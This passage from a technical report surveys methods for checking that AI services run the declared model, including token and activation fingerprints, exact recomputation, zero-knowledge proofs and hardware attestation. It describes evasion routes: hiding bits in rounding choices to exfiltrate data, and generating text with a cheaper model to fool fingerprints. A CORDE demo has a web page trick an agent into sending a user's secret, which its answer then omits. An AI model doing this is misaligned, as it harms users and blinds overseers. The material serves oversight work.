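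4. The score for that position is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider claims to have sampled. The verifier caps very large scores so that a few outliers do not dominate.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and rejects the batch if the average exceeds a threshold, which comes from honest runs on trusted machines.

The verifier feeds the provider's answer to the reference model, so an early difference does not invalidate the comparison of later tokens, as it would if the verifier generated a new answer.

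Suppose the reference logits for three tokens are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.1, so the verifier expects the second token. A provider scores 0 if it claims the second token, 0.3 if it claims the first, and 2.5 if it claims the third.

An honest provider could have picked the first token only if rounding had shifted the gap between the two logits by at least 0.3, which is rare. Karvonen and colleagues found that only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12 when they ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, while one in 100 scored above 1.04 when they ran a 4-bit copy. Honest runs occasionally produce scores much larger than 0.3, so the verifier needs an average rather than a single score.

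### How many tokens the check needs

The researchers tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They deliberately misconfigured the provider's side and measured how well the average score separated those runs from honest ones. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check, when the verifier accepted several hardware setups as honest.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 8-bit storage of intermediate values | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
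|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Three hundred tokens is a few paragraphs, so this method is far more sensitive than the tests that compare distributions. A verifier who tolerates few false alarms needs somewhat more tokens. If we count only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens falls from 0.999 to 0.977, and it takes 1,000 tokens to reach 1. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate values at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method needs this many because even the 4-bit copies chose the same token as the reference more than 90% of the time, and a matching token gives no information about the arithmetic that produced it.

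At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected the change in temperature no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens. It failed because the hardware was mixed. The verifier had to accept all the variation between two types of chip, and the temperature change had a small effect by comparison. When provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The two smaller models gave nearly the same results on every setup. Qwen3-30B varied more, and the researchers do not know whether this is due to the serving software or to the model's design, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

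Someone also has to decide which variation is acceptable. For Qwen3-30B, a second serving program produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. When they included it, 8-bit storage became hard to detect too.

Sharing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check, which uses no seed, measures the average probability that the reference model assigns to the provider's tokens. A provider running a 4-bit copy can defeat this check by lowering the temperature until the average looks right. This trick did not work against Token-DiFR, because a fixed seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position, and rarely more than two or three.

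### Live services and temperature zero

Few commercial services let a customer choose the seed and also disclose how they sample. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so a customer can run the check without knowing the seed or the sampling method. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran the check this way on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

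Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score here therefore does not show that the model was worse. A reference implementation has to match the whole configuration, including text the customer never sees.

A provider could also run the right model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. The verifier therefore needs the seeds to check ordinary traffic. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common sampling procedure, which would slow their services very little because sampling takes a small share of the computing time. They have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up responses by having a small model propose tokens that the large model accepts or replaces. The provider would also have to record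 whether each proposed token was accepted or replaced so that the verifier could check those answers.

### A reference in the wrong number format

The reference must also use the provider's declared number format. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments of three small models as malicious. The verifier had compared them with a full-precision reference, so ordinary rounding effects looked like tampering.

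The format matters for safety as well as for false alarms, because a model can pass safety tests at full precision and act differently once quantised. Raising the threshold until honest 4-bit services pass could therefore let a harmful model through. The researchers instead compared each 4-bit service with a trusted 4-bit baseline, and the test then flagged every malicious model they tried and no honest one. This solves the problem only if the provider says which format it uses and someone has run the safety tests in that format.

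### Fingerprints of internal activity

A provider can make the check much faster by sending some of the model's activations along with its text. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. Each multiplies its list of activations by P, which compresses several thousand numbers into a few. The verifier then measures the distance between the two results:

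d = ‖P a − P â‖

Here a is the provider's list of activations and â is the verifier's. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large d means that the original lists differ. Activations show small changes even where the chosen tokens match. The method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and it detected 8-bit storage just as well from 16 tokens. The provider and verifier do not need to share a sampling seed.

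*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses activations differently, keeping only the 128 largest from the last layer because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. To avoid sending the position of each value, the provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends its coefficients. For example, if there were only two points, with value 5 at position 1 and value 9 at position 3, the polynomial would be the line 3 + 2x, and the provider would send 3 and 2. The verifier puts its own positions into the formula and checks that the resulting values are close enough to its own. A fingerprint for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full activations.

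In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC accepted every honest run across two types of chip and rejected every run with the wrong model or an altered system prompt, including a short prompt that told the model always to praise tacos. Its margin for telling 8-bit arithmetic from 16-bit was small, and the researchers think this distinction may be reliable only when the original run and the check use the same hardware and software. Activation-DiFR reached the same accuracy as TOPLOC with 25 to 75% less data.

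Matching activations show that the declared model produces these numbers when given this text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small, cheap model, then run the declared model on that answer to get the activations. The fingerprint would match, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the main reason to cheat, because the provider has to run the large model anyway. But a model needs less compute to read a text than to write it, which is why verification is practical. Estimates of how much faster reading is range from three to five times in their paper to as much as 100 times in Ong and colleagues', so a dishonest provider could save a good deal. Token-DiFR can detect this because it checks each token against the one the large model would have sampled. Karvonen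 and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

### Exact recomputation

A dishonest provider can exploit any tolerance for rounding differences. Suppose that an honest computation could have produced either of two tokens at 20 positions in an answer. A provider that deliberately chooses between them can hide 20 bits in the answer, and a million such answers could carry 2.5 megabytes out of a monitored facility. A provider might also blame rounding for small discrepancies that come from modified software or unreported extra requests.

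Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers can often do without a tolerance. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran several families of models on Nvidia chips with ordinary serving software. With the conditions held fixed, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. A verifier can reproduce the model's calculations exactly if the provider records:

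- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format served
- how the provider divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Most of these stay the same from one request to the next. The batch size changes constantly, but it adds only one number per pass. To check the sampled tokens, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

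The exceptions were some models with weights stored as small integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Their software used a kernel that adds results in whatever order the cores finish, so even the provider could not have repeated the calculation exactly. Another kernel for the same kind of weights gave repeatable results, so a regulator could require providers to use repeatable kernels.

The verifier does not need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For a small Qwen model, it exactly reproduced about 71 million intermediate values in an attention block. This could help an overseer who cannot buy the provider's chips or does not trust them. The emulator does not yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Qwen3-30B and most leading models. It also covers only Nvidia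 hardware, and the study did not examine training, where kernels more often add numbers in an unpredictable order.

Emulation is slow, so the verifier would check a random sample. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day for a large model would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the emulator's overhead.

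The estimate assumes that the 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. This grouping doesn't affect the chance of detection if false records are scattered at random. But if the provider falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent checks, and the chance of catching misreporting in 0.1% of batches falls to about 5%.

Batch-invariant kernels would spare the provider from recording the batch size, but they would also hide it. With ordinary kernels, an unreported request in the batch can change the last digits of the numbers computed for the other answers, and these rounding differences help reveal hidden work. An overseer worried about hidden work might therefore prefer kernels whose results depend on the batch size. Even those results don't always reveal the batch size. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that the batch size no longer affected how the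 model processed the prompt, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when it wrote the answer.

An exact match also doesn't show that the software is correct. If the declared software contains a fault like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, a verifier who runs the same software on the same type of chip will reproduce the faulty output exactly. Checking against independent software is better at catching such faults, but the verifier then has to allow for rounding differences again.

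### A tolerance for every operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, keep a tolerance but apply it to each operation in the network separately. A large model performs thousands of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the rounding error in each one has a mathematical limit. For a sum of n numbers x_i, the error is at most

γ Σ|x_i|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error from one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. When a computer adds 4,096 numbers, the error cannot exceed about 0.024% of their combined size. Rounding errors usually cancel to some extent, so a less cautious bound that holds at least 99.93% of the time is about 16 times smaller. For the language models in the study, the errors that Yao and colleagues measured on four types of chip were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. They therefore also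 set thresholds at three times the largest errors they measured.

The provider publishes a commitment to its result, which stands unless somebody reruns the model and challenges it within a set time. In a dispute, the provider divides the network into parts and commits to the values passed between them, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is out of tolerance. They repeat this within that part until a single operation remains. With two parts per round, that takes 11 to 13 rounds for the models tested, and the challenger does about as much computation as one ordinary run, sometimes less. If the error in the remaining operation exceeds the theoretical limit, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured thresholds.

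The researchers tested the tolerances by making small changes at many operations, each within its limit, to try to alter the model's final output. Up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the less cautious theoretical bound. None succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when the researchers tripled those thresholds. The system also raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3% by the 3/n rule.

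These results are for 32-bit arithmetic, whereas most services use 16 bits or fewer. A single rounding error in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can be 65,536 times larger than in the 32-bit format, so the thresholds and the attacks would need retesting. The design also depends on somebody choosing to rerun the model and on an honest majority in the committee. Yao and colleagues use deposits, fines and random audits to encourage both. A challenge does end with evidence about one specific operation, whereas a high Token-DiFR score shows only that something in the configuration differs.

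### Who can hold the reference copy

All these methods need the weights, so at first only the developer of a closed model can run the reference.

Developers could still benefit a lot from checking their own systems. A company that reran a small random sample of its traffic on a separate system could notice a faulty server before customers complained, and one pass over each sampled answer takes little compute. This would help with accidents, but outsiders would have to trust the company to run the checks and report failures.

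Giving a regulator or an independent auditor a copy of the model would make the check credible to others. The auditor could compare the copy's hash with the hash of the checkpoint that was tested for safety, so a successful recomputation would link live answers to the test results. But the auditor would have to protect one of the developer's most valuable assets from theft, run hardware large enough for the model, and receive every update, along with the system prompts and routing rules. Developers might reasonably object that each extra copy makes a leak more likely. The auditor could instead work on an isolated machine at the developer's premises, if it had some way to trust that machine.

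The auditor also needs real requests to check, since the provider may recognise test prompts. The provider can commit to every prompt, seed and answer as it serves them, and the auditor can choose afterwards which ones to open, so the provider cannot know in advance which answers it will have to justify. However, the auditor would read customers' private conversations, so regulators would need rules about consent and what the auditor may keep.

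Even this arrangement covers only the requests that the provider records. A provider could leave some out, so proposals for verifying agreements between rival states combine recomputation with monitoring of the data centre. If a developer refuses to let the weights leave its control, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced an answer.

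## Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation

A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without a copy of the model, so even customers of a closed model could check that it produced the answers they received. But the provider has to do far more computing than producing the answer requires.

### From weights to a proof

The method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
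2. It writes the network as a set of equations that link every number in the computation to the numbers it came from. All the equations hold only if every step is correct.
3. After answering a prompt, it computes a proof that it has weights matching the commitment, and intermediate values, that satisfy all the equations for this prompt and answer.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

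The proof depends on random challenges that the provider cannot predict. To avoid a live exchange with each verifier, the provider derives the challenges from a hash of everything it has written in the proof so far. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which the provider commits to the weights and can open the commitment a little at a time. An ordinary hash would be less suitable because the provider would have to reveal the whole weights file to open it. Sable treats a block of n weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at 2n points. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than n points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the values. Sable then hashes the values in groups, hashes the hashes, and continues until only a short commitment remains. The provider can later reveal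 a few values and show that they are among those it committed to.

### Checking one matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products. Suppose a provider claims that A times B equals C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

and semicolons separate the rows. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but it is cheaper to pick a random vector x and compare A(Bx) with Cx. With x = (2, 3), Bx is (28, 38) and A(Bx) is (104, 236). Cx is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Cx would be (104, 239) and the claim would fail.

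Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The check takes only 3n², because it never multiplies two matrices. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

A wrong C can pass if x hides the error. In the example, an error in the last entry goes unnoticed when the second number in x is 0. Proof systems make this very unlikely by calculating modulo a large prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. If the verifier draws each number in x at random from 0 to p − 1, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. The provider must commit to C before it learns x, because otherwise it could choose an error that x hides.

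### What sumcheck adds

The random-vector check takes little computation, but the verifier needs all three matrices, including the one with the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol reduces the claim to a single number from each matrix.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Take the sum 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which combines the lists (2, 3) and (4, 5). The lines a(t) = 2 + t and b(t) = 4 + t pass through these numbers at t = 0 and t = 1. The provider sends their product:

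g(t) = 8 + 6t + t²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, then picks a random t, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 168. It then only has to confirm that a(10) × b(10) = 12 × 14 = 168. A provider that claimed a total of 24 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 8 + 7t + t², which gives 178 at t = 10. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim almost always fails when t can take billions of values.

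With longer lists, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the provider supplies the number that depends on the weights, with a proof that it is consistent with the commitment. The other number depends on the activations that entered the layer, so it becomes a claim about the previous layer. The verifier works backwards in this way from the answer until it reaches the prompt.

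A zero-knowledge version adds random masks to the commitment and the messages so that they reveal nothing about the weights. Sable does not have these masks yet. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 of Sable's proofs could reconstruct every weight, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

### Softmax and rounding

Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications, but a model also uses softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The attention layers use softmax too, to set how much each token draws on every earlier one. Softmax needs exponentials and division, which take many additions and multiplications to build.

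Proof systems usually replace the exponential with a public table. Sable subtracts each score from the highest score in its row and looks up the difference in the table to get a whole number between 0 and 1,024. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give roughly 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing each by their total gives 66%, 24% and 9%, almost exactly the true values. The provider then proves that every input-output pair appears in the table. A proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups of all kinds.

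These lookups can take up most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies similar methods to proofs of training, reports that softmax took 56 to 64% of it in four models with between one and two billion weights. The number of attention scores also grows with the square of the text's length. Sable needed 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384.

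Floating-point arithmetic is also a problem, because a proof needs one exact answer for every step and the last digits of a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. Proof systems therefore run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rounding rule. The proof must also show that each value lies in an allowed range, because modular arithmetic treats some different numbers as equal. Modulo 101, for example, 150 and 49 are the same number, so without a range check a provider could pass off one as the other.

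The whole-number version is less accurate. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual 16-bit model. The two agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles, while a common 8-bit format agreed with the 16-bit model at 95.5%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the score fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. More precise attention inputs would recover about a third of the lost text-prediction accuracy, but they would exceed the limits on number size that the proof relies on.

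An auditor should treat the whole-number model as a new configuration and run the safety tests on it directly. Ordinary quantisation can weaken refusals while barely changing general ability, which is all Solberg measured.

### Costs from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024, the system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A compiler released in 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (March 2026) put the typical overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times or more and judged that full proofs of large models still appeared infeasible.

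Proofs have become much faster to produce since then. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that keeps the weights secret. Anthropic and its academic collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds.

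| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 16 billion | 32.5 billion |
| Tokens in the test | 2,048 | 24 × 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Seconds per 1,000 tokens and billion parameters | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The second-to-last row suggests a 40- to 50-fold improvement in two years. Newer chips account for some of it, since zkLLM ran on an older A100.

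Proving a model's answer still takes much more computation than producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as a fast serving program running the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, and about 90 times as long as a faster program. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents.

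Checking a proof takes less computation than generating one. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. The provider also spends 39 minutes committing to the model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Sable's proofs are larger, at roughly 110 to 500 megabytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

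FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second can mislead because, by default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the one token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply as valid even if the provider cut it short. A Sable proof covers every token in the reply, as well as the sampling and the rule for when to stop.

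Neither system has been shown to handle long conversations. FlashProve's published tests stop at 1,024 tokens, and Sable ran out of memory at about 32,000, while coding agents often work with far more. Other provers are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured one that took 526 seconds on ordinary processors to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019.

As with recomputation, an auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Proving one request in 1,000 at FlashProve's overhead would add roughly 7 to 9% to the provider's computing bill. One H100 could produce proofs for 300 windows in under 50 minutes, and that many would give a 95% chance of catching a substitution in 1% of answers.

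### Checking only part of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the overhead further by checking only a small part of each computation. The provider commits to every activation in the network. The verifier picks one value in the output at random and recalculates it from the committed weights and the activations that feed into it. It then picks one of those activations and does the same, continuing back to the input.

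Checking activations along a path between the prompt and the output works better than checking scattered activations, because two models' activations often differ noticeably only in the later layers. Scattered checks could easily fall in early layers and find nothing wrong. A path also links the output to the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger. Unlike a full proof, the method reveals some weights and activations, so it is not zero-knowledge, and it does not guarantee that every step was correct. Its formal guarantee, other-model soundness, is that the client can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. This guarantee may not cover an 8-bit copy that behaves almost like the original.

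The guarantee also rests on experiments with an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The check caught every substituted model whose behaviour was very different. Several methods of forging activations, including gradient descent, all failed. A cleverer attack might succeed, so the method is most useful where customers send many requests and a provider would face a heavy penalty if caught.

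*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to a different problem, the mismatch between whole-number and floating-point models. The provider serves its normal floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. It then proves, in zero knowledge, that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding tolerance. Because each check starts from the block's recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix products, no honestly computed block failed.

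If a share σ of the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

At σ = 0.5, ten checks would miss the bad blocks about once in 1,000 attempts. But a provider that derives the challenges from a hash can change something trivial and try again until the checks miss them. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the number of checks required to 105 in each of three categories.

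With these default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the common ways to save money, such as using a smaller model or quantising all the weights, affect more than half. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also slow, needing 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even with fewer checks than the default.

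### What a valid proof covers

A full proof shows that running the committed weights on a given prompt, using the specified arithmetic, produces the given answer. This checks execution more strictly than recomputation can. Rerunning faulty software can reproduce its mistakes, but a provider could not prove a faulty answer because it would not satisfy the proof's equations.

A proof shows that the deployed model is the audited one only if the commitment belongs to the audited model. A provider could commit to an untested model and issue valid proofs for it. Solberg therefore requires the verifier to get the commitment from a public registry, never from the server. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the commitment. For a closed model, the auditor could compute it from the tested checkpoint. Alternatively, the auditor could demand a proof with every test answer and publish the commitment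 used in those proofs, without ever needing to hold the weights.

A hidden system prompt also changes the input, so in Sable the verifier must see the complete text that entered the model. Song's design instead commits to hidden prompts, which keeps them secret and prevents the provider from swapping them unnoticed. Neither approach helps with requests for which the provider supplies no proof. A proof also doesn't show which chip did the work or what else the provider's chips were doing.

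Nor does a proof offer any evidence on the conduct question, since a provider can issue valid proofs for a backdoored model too.

### Proofs or trusted hardware

The main argument for proofs over attestation is that they require no trust in a chip maker. Song points out that with attestation, the verifier depends on the maker's secret keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to physical leaks. A proof depends on mathematics and a few well-studied assumptions, such as the security of a hash function. It works on any chip, and rival companies or governments can check it without agreeing on a trusted supplier.

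Anyone relying on a proof must trust the program that checks it. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs that their protocol is sound, along with a slow reference verifier that those proofs cover. The faster verifier gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

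Proofs have a computational overhead of 70 to 90 times, which rules out proving all of a large service's traffic but is practical for random audits. The rounding mismatch is harder to avoid. An honest provider that serves its usual floating-point model will sometimes give an answer that the whole-number version would not, and it cannot produce a proof for that answer. FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token answer would almost certainly contain at least one mismatch.

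A provider can remove the mismatch by serving the whole-number model to everyone, but its customers then get slower and slightly worse answers. Companies competing on quality and speed have little reason to do this unless a regulator or a large customer insists. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, and governments might well insist on the whole-number model for that purpose.

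## Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a provider keep serving its usual floating-point model at close to normal speed. The verifier checks a report signed by the chip instead of checking the arithmetic, and has to trust the chip and its maker.

The attestation report describes a trusted execution environment (TEE). On current servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which contains an operating system and its applications. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operator never sees. Intel and AMD sell processors that can do this.

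### From a key in the chip to a private connection

Details differ between makers, but an attestation generally takes six steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip its own secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
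4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and the hash of a public key that the protected software has just created.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, then compares the measurements with published reference values.
6. The verifier opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching secret key can read.

Many systems combine the measurements into one value by hashing them in a chain:

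m_i = H(m_{i−1} ‖ H(c_i))

Here c_i is the i-th component to load, H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one value after another. Changing a component, or loading the same components in a different order, changes the final value. A malicious program that loads late can extend the chain, but it cannot restore an earlier value.

The random number stops a provider from running the audited software once and showing customers the saved report for years. The connection key stops a provider from producing genuine reports on one machine while answering customers from another. If the encrypted connection ends inside the attested environment, the other machine cannot read the prompts unless the attested software passes them on, and a reviewer could find that in its code. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination attested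 TLS, after the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

### Extending the chain to an Nvidia GPU

A report from the central processor alone is not enough for a language model, because a graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the computation. Nvidia introduced the first commercial system for protecting GPU computation in its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. The GPU can provide this protection only when used with a confidential virtual machine.

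Nvidia has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by tracing the calls that Nvidia's drivers make and comparing them with the company's patents. Each GPU has a secret fused into its silicon. As the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. It then combines the secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware would give a different key.

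A program inside the confidential virtual machine then checks the GPU:

- It collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
- It requests the GPU's report, which has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings, and checks the signature.
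- It downloads the reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, which Nvidia has also signed, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

The customer does not have to repeat these checks. If the processor's report includes the measurement of the checking program, a customer who accepts that report can trust that the program examined the GPU.

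The system treats the connection between processor and GPU as untrusted. Nvidia's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100 for different kinds of traffic. Data leaves the virtual machine encrypted and stays in ordinary memory until the GPU decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. A firewall blocks the server's operator from accessing that part and most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register positions with the protection switched on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia has not documented what most of its registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why those 1,042 remain exposed.

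### Tying in the weights

None of these measurements has to include the model. A weights file is often too large to store in the software image, so the machine downloads it after starting. A provider could pass every check described so far and then load different weights.

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany closed this gap with CORDE, a system they published in November 2026. They put the expected hashes of the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration file inside the software image. When the machine starts, a small program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the expected hashes. The serving program, vLLM, can load the model only if they match. The processor's report covers the image and the commands that start each program.

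If the provider swaps the weights, the startup program stops. If the provider edits the expected hashes or removes the check, the image's measurement changes and customers' software rejects the report. The startup commands matter because an option in them can make a serving program quantise the weights as it loads them. A system prompt stored in the image gets the same protection, but one that the provider sends with each request does not.

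With hardware attestation, an auditor can link a safety test to a live service without holding the weights. The auditor tests the attested system and publishes its measurements, and each customer's software compares them with the attestation report it receives. This check covers every answer sent over the attested connection, whereas audits by recomputation or cryptographic proof usually cover only a sample.

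CORDE's main purpose is to control what happens to users' data. An AI agent often has to send information to outside services, such as a search engine. Before anything derived from a user's data leaves the protected environment, CORDE records its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. In one demonstration, a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer did not mention this, but the log contained the request. Over 723 agent tasks, logging added 0.44% to the average time, and all 13,402 requests that reached the outside server had matching log entries. Such a log also provides some evidence on the conduct question, because it shows what an agent sent.

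Attesting that the right program is running does not establish which copy is running or what data that copy holds. Without a further check, a provider could run two copies of the logging software, record disclosures in one and show users the other, and both copies would pass attestation. CORDE therefore gives each log its own key and requires the AI service to report which key it writes to. Verifiers of other systems face the same problem whenever the choice of copy or its data matters.

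A matching measurement also doesn't show that the software is trustworthy. Someone has to review the code behind the reference value, and each update changes that value and requires another review. Shiina and colleagues used an automatic checker to look for ways that their agent software and its libraries could leak data, but they trusted vLLM without checking it.

### Hashing a 100-gigabyte model

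Checking the weights at startup can be slow. The common hash function SHA-256 reads a file in 64-byte blocks and needs the result from one block before it can finish the next, so adding processor cores does not speed up hashing a single file. A 100-gigabyte file has about 1.6 billion blocks.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to verify a 100-gigabyte model and tens of minutes to verify one approaching a terabyte. These estimates may be too high, because they also give a figure of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Even a minute's delay is inconvenient for a provider that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

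Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs move the hashing to the GPU. Their program splits the file into chunks and hashes many of them at the same time. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. GPU memory can supply data at a terabyte per second or more, compared with about 100 gigabytes per second for an ordinary processor's memory. Updating the hash after a change also takes less computation. If the file has 1,024 chunks and only one changes, the program rehashes that chunk and recalculates the ten hashes above it. The final value differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so the auditor and the provider must agree on the method and the chunk size.

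The design should also shorten the time between checking the weights and using them. If a processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker might alter them on the way. Hashing them where the model will run would prevent this. But the paper's sample code hashes the file and then reads it from disk again to load the model, so someone could still swap the file in between.

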